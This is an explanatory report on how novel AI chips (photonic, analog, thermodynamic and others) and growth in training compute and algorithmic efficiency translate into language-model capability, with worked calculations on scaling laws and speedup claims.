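The American company Lightmatter described one of the most complete photonic processors in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025). The processor ran an image classifier, a language model and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of ordinary electronics. It did 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. The prototype was impressive engineering, but it was no more efficient than an H100, which reaches about 1.4 trillion per watt at peak.

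Light is already useful for carrying data. Since TPU v4, Google has used switches with tiny movable mirrors to connect racks of TPUs and route data around broken machines. Optical links could therefore raise the usable speed of AI clusters well before optical arithmetic does.

Analog in-memory chips store each parameter as the conductance (how easily current flows) of a tiny device. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. A grid of these devices can therefore multiply a matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving the matrix.

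Analog chips are hard to keep accurate because no two devices are exactly alike and their conductances drift over time, as Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. Engineers may have to retrain or adjust a model for each chip and repeat this later. Converting currents back into digital numbers can also take more energy and space than the multiplication itself. Several of the researchers behind the review work for a company that makes analog computers, so they have little reason to exaggerate these problems.

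Analog chips work best with parameters that stay fixed, but language models store new intermediate results for every token of a conversation. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) finds that analog noise in these results makes a model's predictions worse, especially when it affects the first few tokens or the most recent ones.

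Training on analog chips is harder still because it constantly changes the parameters, and many analog devices wear out when they are rewritten repeatedly. *Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analog chips could train networks 100 to 1,000 times as efficiently as GPUs, but Ulmann and colleagues treat inference as the main target. They note that the usual training algorithm suits analog circuits poorly, though newer ones may work better.

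### Superconducting, reversible and thermodynamic chips

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch with very little energy, but they usually work at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 74 watts of electricity to remove one watt of heat at that temperature, and real ones need several hundred. The chip itself must therefore use several hundred times less energy per operation than a GPU to match the GPU's efficiency once cooling is included. Superconducting memory also stores much less data in a given area than ordinary memory, which is a serious problem for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

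Reversible chips are designed to avoid erasing information. The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Dally's figure of 1.5 picojoules for a multiplication and addition is roughly 500 million times as much. Even if each such operation erases a thousand bits, there is plenty of room for improvement. In the usual reversible design, the circuit changes its voltages gradually and recovers most of the energy. Running ten times as slowly cuts the loss per operation to about a tenth, but the developer then needs ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. This would suit a developer who is limited by electricity rather than by money for chips.

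Thermodynamic chips use the random electrical noise that other chips suppress. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) presents the Z1, a chip with about 269,000 "p-bits", circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1 with probabilities the user can set. Each p-bit connects to 16 neighbours, and together they produce random samples from a chosen distribution. The chip should draw less than a watt. Extropic has finished the design and plans early access in 2027. Early users have already received dozens of small prototypes based on an earlier chip. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) describes another design, Normal Computing's CN101.

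Extropic claims up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs "for the right workloads". The evidence for such figures comes mostly from models of the hardware. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026), which describes software for thermodynamic chips, runs all its demonstrations on a simulated device. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) calculates a gain in energy efficiency of more than 10 million times for recognising handwritten digits, again for hardware that nobody has built.

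Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) makes a claim closer to today's AI. It reports that Z1 chips working with conventional ones would have over 100 times the energy efficiency of an H100, also an estimated figure, on a model similar to a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model uses 4-bit parameters and has only four connections into each output. MindStudio reports that such sparse models need about 10 times the computation to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. If the 100-fold figure doesn't already allow for that, the saving at equal quality would be closer to 10-fold.

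### A checklist for "100 times faster"

Six details largely determine whether a large reported speedup is a useful gain. The table applies them to one published claim. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100-fold speedup over Nvidia's H100. The design handles attention, the step in which a language model compares the newest token with earlier ones.

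| Check | What to ask | The analog attention claim |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Which chip, running which software? | A real H100 with a well-optimised attention program |
| Model | Do people still use it? | GPT-2, with 124 million parameters |
| Number format | How many bits on each side? | 3 to 5 bits on the analog side |
| Batch size | How many requests at once? | One |
| Accuracy | Does the model work as well? | 41.8% on average, against 43.0% for the public GPT-2 |
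| Whole system | Did anyone measure all of it? | No; simulated circuits, for attention only |

The analog design by Leroux and colleagues does well on accuracy. Their adapted model scores slightly higher than an ordinary GPT-2 that they trained for the same number of steps, which scored 41.5%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the analog design scores 51.7%, which is below the public model's 55.1% but above the ordinary model they trained themselves. They attribute the gap with the public model to differences in training length.

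The job is far too small for an H100 to be a fair baseline. The analog circuit takes 65 nanoseconds, so a 100-fold gap implies that the GPU takes about 6.5 microseconds. The data for one layer is about 3 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, which an H100 could read in 1 microsecond at full bandwidth. Most of the GPU's time therefore probably goes on fixed delays, such as starting the program. With a larger model or more users, those delays would matter less, and the analog circuit's advantage could shrink to about 15-fold.

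The last row of the table matters most. Leroux and colleagues simulated one small array and multiplied the results to represent a full attention unit. They state clearly that they left out the model's other layers. If attention takes 20% of the time to produce a token, making it 100 times as fast makes the whole model only about 1.25 times as fast. If attention takes 50%, the whole model becomes about twice as fast. The result is good evidence that analog attention is worth testing on a chip, but the 100-fold figure is a poor basis for forecasting the speed of future language models.

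Some researchers choose a baseline that makes their own result look smaller, which makes it easier to trust. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) compares chips that generate random numbers with an A100 GPU. Published estimates put the A100 at 50 to 300 billion random numbers per second, but it reached about 1,000 billion in the paper's own test, and the comparison uses this higher figure.

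### What fast token generation changes

Fast generation helps most when each step depends on the one before. An AI agent reasons, calls a tool such as a web search or a software test, reads the result and reasons again. Ali and colleagues model the time for a task, which in simplified form is

time = steps × (time to first token + tokens per step × time per token + tool time)

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and writes 1,000 tokens in each. The table ignores the time to first token.

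| Tool time per step | At 100 tokens per second | At 2,000 tokens per second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 750 seconds | 275 seconds | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 seconds | 525 seconds | 50 seconds | 10.5 times |

Generation is 20 times as fast in both rows, but slow tools take away most of the benefit. Once generation takes less time than the tools do, a faster ordinary processor to run the tools may help more than a faster AI chip. All About Circuits gives this as a reason that Google now pairs its newest TPUs with its own general-purpose processors.

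Failures can also cancel a speed advantage. If each step fails with probability p and a failure means starting again, Ali and colleagues estimate that a task of K steps takes (1 − p)^−K times as much work. With a 2% failure rate, 50 steps take 2.7 times the work and 100 steps take 7.5 times. They say that this failure rate cancels a twofold speed advantage on a 20-step task, but their formula gives only 1.5 times the work at 20 steps and doesn't reach twice the work until about 35. Saving progress after every step removes nearly all of the extra work, so the problem mainly affects badly designed agents.

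Reinforcement learning has the same step-by-step structure, because each round of attempts uses the model that the last round improved. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, the longest attempt in each round is 100,000 tokens, and each update takes 2 minutes. The run takes 13 days at 100 tokens per second and 2 days at 2,000 tokens per second. Developers can get part of this gain on ordinary GPUs by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself.

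Only some fast chips can generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because the chips must load the model's new parameters after every update. Cerebras and Groq chips can do this, but a Taalas chip can change only its adapters. A shorter training run also doesn't necessarily cost less, because fast chips may cost more per token. In that case, a developer with a fixed budget gets fewer attempts, though it gets them sooner.

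Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text, gains nothing from faster token generation. Because the text already exists, the chips can process thousands of tokens at once, and their speed at arithmetic mostly determines how long training takes. The WSE-3 has an advertised 16-bit peak of 125 petaflop/s and 57 times the area of an H100, which works out to 2.2 petaflop/s per H100-sized piece of silicon. The H100 reaches about 2 petaflop/s when its figure also assumes sparsity. Per unit of area, the wafer therefore has almost no advantage in arithmetic, despite its much higher bandwidth. A forecaster should count such chips towards faster reinforcement learning and agents, but leave the estimate of pretraining compute unchanged.

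### The hardware lottery

Makers of experimental chips often respond to poor results on existing models by arguing that different models would suit their hardware better. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued more generally in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Researchers knew how to train neural networks with several layers by the 1980s, but the method became dominant only after 2012, when GPUs designed for video games made large networks practical.

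Specialised chips could make the problem worse. If every laboratory owns chips for multiplying large matrices, an idea that relies on other operations will look slow in its first tests, and few people will pay for a chip to give it a fair trial. Hooker's examples include capsule networks, a design for recognising images that runs poorly on GPUs and TPUs.

TPUs have stayed useful as neural networks have changed, which partly answers critics who warned that a chip designed for the networks of the day would soon be out of date. Google designed the TPU v2 before its researchers published the transformer, yet within 15 months transformers made up 21% of Google's AI work, and by 2026 the share was 74%. TPUs still follow the same basic design. Matrix multiplication evidently suits a wider range of models than the critics expected.

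But the same history fits Hooker's argument. Transformers process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps a matrix unit busy. Recurrent networks, which read one token after another, have fallen below 0.5% of Google's AI work. Hardware is probably only part of the explanation, since Leroux and colleagues note that transformers also train more stably at large scale than newer rivals such as Mamba. Designers also adapt chips to models. Vahdat says Google designed its latest TPUs together with its AI researchers, which should help whichever models those researchers already favour.

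Both sides' evidence points to a long delay for any chip that needs a new kind of model. Its maker has to finish the chip, write the software and find a model that competes with transformers, which thousands of researchers have spent years improving. Extropic is attempting all three and has so far reached roughly the level of GPT-2. A forecaster could reasonably assign a small chance to one of these designs succeeding, but should expect several years of warning, with good results on small models before any effect on frontier models.

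## Converting usable computing into model capability

A forecaster who has estimated a chip's usable speed can turn it into training compute with one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Repeating that run on 200,000 chips, the number in the original Colossus, would take 72 days if each chip had a 16-bit peak of 1,000 teraflop/s and ran at 40% utilisation. It would take 138 days at 21% utilisation, the level Reflection AI reached when Beam's training ran smoothly.

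A new chip changes peak speed and utilisation, but it doesn't directly affect how many chips a developer buys or how long they run. Those two factors have added more to training compute than chip speed has.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

Epoch AI studied 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest of its time. To explain the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute, it fitted a separate trend to each part of the formula.

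| Part of the formula | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 times | 27% |

Because the growth rates multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of the logarithms. Utilisation may also have risen by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 of the models had usable figures. The three rates in the table multiply to 3.6, while the training compute of these models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in the data. Among the five largest models of each period, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth.

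The same growth looks different in dollars. Chip speed per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so its share of a fivefold increase is

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.40 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 25%

The other three-quarters of the growth comes from spending, which pays for more chips and longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in speed per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed rate. If speed per dollar doubled every year instead, and spending kept growing at the same rate, training compute would grow sevenfold a year. A fall in spending growth from 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year would cancel that gain.

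Spending on computing shows little sign of falling so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though these totals include inference as well as training.

Run length will probably stop contributing first. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a certain date. Starting later means less time to train, but it also means better chips and better methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor g each year, a run that lasts T years and uses what was available at its start achieves an amount of training proportional to

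T × g^(−T)

The best length for a training run, in years, is T = 1 ÷ ln g, where g is the combined yearly improvement from chips and methods. With chip speed per dollar improving 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold, g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's estimate, which has a 90% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 months. Frontier runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach this length around 2027, although developers who can add new chips partway through have less reason to stop there. Faster hardware progress would shorten the best length because developers would gain more by waiting for newer chips. If speed per dollar doubled every year, the best length would be 6.7 months.

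### The Chinchilla scaling law

More training compute lowers a model's error, called the loss, by a fairly predictable amount. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens.

The best-known scaling law takes its name from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

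L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- A ÷ N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B ÷ D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.
- A and B set the size of the two extra losses, and α and β set how fast they shrink.

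The two extra losses together are the reducible error. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a larger model has to learn from less text on a fixed budget. The best compromise makes N grow in proportion to C^(β ÷ (α + β)) and D in proportion to C^(α ÷ (α + β)), where C is training compute. Putting these into the formula makes both extra losses shrink at the same rate:

reducible error ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ ÷ (α + β)

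Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, which gives γ = 0.155. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70, a 30% reduction.

Those constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for about 240 of the models from a figure in the original paper and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best answer. Rounding β to 0.28 in print added further error. With the corrected values, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, γ rises to 0.178 and ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 34%.

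The table uses the corrected constants and assumes the best split between parameters and text.

| Training compute, FLOP | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 1.880 |
| 10^27 | 0.042 | 1.859 |

Halving the reducible error takes 49 times as much training compute, or about two and a half years of compute growth at the current rate. A chip that raises training compute 1.5-fold cuts the reducible error by 7%.

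The lower rows are a long extrapolation. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes on equal budgets, the largest budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, over 300,000 times less than in the last row. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that more flexible curves fit their data better than the formula does, though they lead to similar conclusions about how to spend a given budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the model sizes in the original paper can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, but that the usual advice of about 20 tokens per parameter holds under all of them.

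*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular shortcut for choosing model size, which fits a parabola to the losses of models trained on equal budgets. The true curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place. Applied to Meta's published data for Llama 3, the shortcut gives too small a model and wastes about 6.5% of a 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP run, or $1.4 million. This loss is much smaller than the difference between two generations of chips.

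### Why lower error is not capability

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can prove a theorem or repair a program, so a model with a lower loss can still be worse at some tasks. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of a large collection of test text, and it averaged 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. But it did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

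A small drop in loss can also matter more than it seems to. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each step of a task, and one failure ruins the task. It then has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If the failure rate falls by 34%, the same proportion as the reducible error, the agent has an even chance of finishing a 104-step task, which is 1.5 times as long, although the total loss has fallen by only about 2%. This model is crude because real agents can notice and correct their mistakes. No formula reliably converts loss into success on useful work, so researchers have to measure the effect of compute on capability directly.

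### What ten times the compute buys

The cleanest way to do this is to compare models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same methods. Ho and colleagues did so for three generations of Meta's Llama models. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and k for the benefit of compute. Their average k works out at about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for ten times the compute. The three families give quite different answers, from about 7 points for Llama 3.1 to 11 for Llama 2, and each contains only four models.

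In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families that the time horizon grows in proportion to training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute goes with tasks 2.8 times as long. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they describe their direct measurements of Llama as less careful than METR's usual ones. Still, their result agrees well with that of Ho and colleagues, whose formula for converting capability into time horizon also gives 2.8 times with their slope for Llama 3.1, but 4.2 times with their average slope.

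The table shows what these slopes imply if methods stay the same.

| Increase in training compute | Cut in reducible error | Gain in ECI points | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 1.6 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 12% | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 25% | 6.4 | 2.1 times |
| 10 times | 34% | 9.2 | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 56% | 18 | 8.1 times |

A developer who gets 1.5 times the training compute from new chips should expect the model to handle tasks that are only about 20% longer.

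Comparisons between models from different years give larger numbers. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plots METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across all the models, the time horizon becomes about 5 times as long for every tenfold increase in compute (R² = 0.73). For the four GPT models alone, it becomes 3.2 times as long.

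The "kind of" in the title is warranted because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the plot overstates the effect of compute alone. The post notes that Qwen2 72B had about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but completes much longer tasks. It also finds that a model's release date predicts its time horizon better than its training compute does, as one would expect if methods were continually improving. The fivefold figure fairly summarizes what has happened as compute grew and methods improved together, but 2.8 is the better estimate for the effect of a new chip alone.

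Even that separation is imperfect, because developers also use chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues include this effect in their model, where more hardware lengthens the time horizon immediately through larger training runs and later through better methods. Comparing models within one family captures only the effect of larger runs.

### How reasoning models changed the relation

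All these slopes come mainly from models that learned almost everything in pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, trained with reinforcement learning. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

DeepSeek's models improved much with little extra training compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on the index. DeepSeek-R1, which the company made from V3 by adding reinforcement learning, came out less than a month later and scores 139.7. On the average slope for Llama, a 6.6-point gain would take about five times the compute, far more than R1's additional training used.

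Growth in training compute can't explain the 14 points a year either. At 9.2 points for each tenfold increase, fivefold annual growth adds 6.4 points a year, less than half of the 14. That is still slightly more than the entire yearly gain of models without reasoning, which would leave nothing for better methods to contribute. Either the Llama slope is too steep for larger models, or the compute used to train those models grew more slowly than the overall trend. Developers publish too little about their training runs to show which.

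The timing gives some reason to doubt that reasoning models caused the whole speed-up. Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, although it dates a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The dates are imprecise, and when Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time. Epoch AI also points out that developers started using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute at inference within the same few months, so the effects are hard to separate.

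Training compute alone is no longer an adequate summary, for a hardware forecast, of what a developer puts into a model. A reasoning model's score also depends on how long it reasons before it answers, which uses inference compute that the training formula leaves out. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, though more pretraining compute still helps.

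Reinforcement learning also makes training FLOP a poorer measure of how much hardware a developer used. A commenter on the forum post considers a model with 2 trillion parameters, 250 billion of them active for each token, that generates 200 answers at a time on 32 Nvidia H200 chips. The commenter estimates that the chips would reach about 12% utilisation, against roughly 40% in pretraining. If a developer moved half of its chip time from pretraining to generating answers this way, average utilisation would drop to 26% and the same chips would do a third fewer operations, even though the resulting model might well be better.

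### Whether returns are shrinking

Researchers disagree about what continued growth in computing will bring. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe two possibilities. If each step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They think no definite answer is possible yet, and note that scaling laws have predicted benchmark results well over limited ranges but have broken down in some cases.

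Adding compute brings shrinking returns. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.048, while going from 10^26 to 10^27 takes a hundred times as much additional compute and lowers it by only 0.021. On the ECI, each 9-point gain takes ten times as much compute as the previous one. Returns may be falling even faster. Llama 3.1 gained 10.1 ECI points between its versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but only 3.5 between 70 billion and 405 billion. Adjusted for the size of each step, the second gain is less than half the first.

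Part of this flattening occurs because Meta trained all three versions on the same text, so the largest had the least text per parameter and got less out of its compute. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, a straight line fitted their points better, with R² rising from 0.906 to 0.949. A curve with falling returns fitted better still, at 0.972, but it has an extra constant to adjust, and two families of models are weak evidence that returns fall.

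People who think returns are holding up can point to the length of the tasks models can complete. Ten times the compute multiplies that length by 2.8, which adds less than two minutes to a one-minute task but 18 hours to a ten-hour one. An employer may well value the second gain far more. The best models' scores have also kept rising by 14 points a year for about two years, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have given developers new ways to turn computing into capability.

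Much of the disagreement is therefore about units, but the measured slopes do rule out proportional returns to effective compute when methods are fixed. Doubling the compute then makes the tasks a model can complete only about 1.4 times as long, and task length is the unit in which returns look largest. Returns have looked proportional only when methods improved along with the hardware. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's time horizons grew at nearly the same rate as its total research computing from 2018 to 2025, when its methods also improved a great deal.

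## Separating better algorithms from faster hardware

Better algorithms usually arrive alongside better chips, so a forecaster has to work out how much each contributed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed that the two gains multiply, as in effective compute. They measured algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 that compute had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Estimates for language models are mostly higher and much less certain.

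### How fast algorithms improve

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of hundreds of models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency grows nearly threefold a year. Three 2025 studies also give estimates: Ho and colleagues' paper on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of time horizons, and Aaron Scher's analysis. Anson Ho compared all four in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026.

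| Study | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | statistical model |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 | statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 | statistical model |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 times | 2 to 200 | fixed performance |

The fixed-performance method finds models that reached the same level of performance at different dates and measures how fast their training compute fell. Often only a handful of models are available for the comparison. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million, times per year.

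A statistical model uses more of the data, but its assumptions can be wrong. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls "clearly false". Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of the original figure.

Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He admits that this guess might change from one day to the next.

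Even this wide range limits how much progress can be attributed to chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip speed per dollar grows 49% a year, chips account for ln 1.49 ÷ (ln 5 + ln g) of the growth in effective compute, where g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|
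| 2 times | 10 times | 17% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 10% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 7% |

This calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware, and there is good evidence that some of it isn't.

### Taking apart a 22,000-fold gain

The gain in the 2024 study adds up to about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to trace that gain to particular inventions. The researchers, mostly at MIT, began with ablation experiments, replacing one modern component of a small transformer with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

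Most of the components had little effect. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the model within a steady range. A better algorithm for adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing how the size of the adjustments varies during training made less than a 5% difference.

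The gains didn't multiply either. When the researchers reverted four components together, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold loss expected from multiplying the individual results. The older components had probably suited one another, so reverting a single one did more harm than reverting all four. A forecaster who multiplies the gains from separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

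The researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard for language before 2017. At about 10^15 FLOP, a tiny amount of training, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates for other improvements are a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the factor of 22,000.

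Most of the missing gain may come from scale. The researchers trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each. With more compute, the transformer's reducible error fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067). Setting the two errors equal shows how many times as much compute the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C:

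gap ∝ C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Ten times the compute therefore widens the gap about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, it grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

A second change, the move to Chinchilla's balance between parameters and text, also matters more at scale. Based on an influential 2020 scaling law, OpenAI had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models instead of more text, a mistake that wastes more compute as budgets grow. The table extrapolates both effects to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023.

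| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and it is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped at about 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 100,000. If the difference between the two slopes varies by up to 25% in either direction, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The ranking is more reliable than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version of the sensitivity test.

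### Progress that depends on more computing

If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, measured algorithmic efficiency can rise even when nobody invents anything. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise built in the same way. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

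By the same formula, a new chip that raises training compute 1.5-fold widens the transformer's lead over the LSTM by about 17%. Some statistical methods would count this as algorithmic progress. Adding the 17% to the chip's effect on capability would count it twice, because the estimate that ten times the compute allows 2.8 times longer tasks comes from families of transformers and already includes this benefit. But forecasts for a world where compute stops growing should be lower, because part of the threefold yearly gain from "algorithms" would stop too.

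For developers with small budgets, hardware may have mattered more than algorithms, but only if "algorithms" excludes better data and tokenizers. At 10^16 FLOP, the paper estimates that algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain, while a doubling every two years, the usual form of Moore's law, gives 32-fold in a decade. That is 41% a year, the same rate at which 16-bit speed per dollar rose from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300. Including the paper's estimates for data and tokenizers would raise the gain from algorithms to about 100-fold.

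*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from tests on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson estimates the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times, but only with enough compute. The benefit of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, also depends on scale. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only when models grew.

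Ho accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. He says capabilities kept improving in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than better use of scale does. Tenfold yearly progress would also imply that DeepSeek-V3 was a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks companies' heavy spending on training data explains part of the gain.

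Some of the gain from data also depends on hardware. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. Researchers who count only the small model's compute see a gain of more than 30-fold, but that leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Faster chips can therefore lead to capable small models that take little compute to train, and this gain looks purely algorithmic.

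### Counting the same gain twice

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the term "algorithmic progress" covers several different things. He estimates that, leaving aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. Seven years at that rate would give a 16,000-fold improvement, which Byrnes finds absurd, though Amodei may have meant only the current rate.

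Byrnes suspects that much of the difference comes from double-counting. Suppose a company reaches 60% utilisation, then buys more chips, and the larger network cuts utilisation to 40%. Its engineers rewrite the software and get back to 60%. They have made training 1.5 times as fast and may record this as an algorithmic gain. But a forecaster who multiplies the number of chips by a constant 60% has already counted that gain.

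New number formats cause the same problem. If a forecaster uses a chip's 4-bit speed as its peak, the hardware estimate already includes the research that made 4-bit training accurate enough. Counting that research again as algorithmic progress would overstate effective compute. The safest rule is to count anything that raises usable FLOP/s as hardware progress, and only reductions in the FLOP needed for a given result as algorithmic progress.

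Byrnes tests this view on nanochat, an open project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Its training costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests this split:

| Source | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5 times |
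| Better data | 8 times |
| Product | 600 times |

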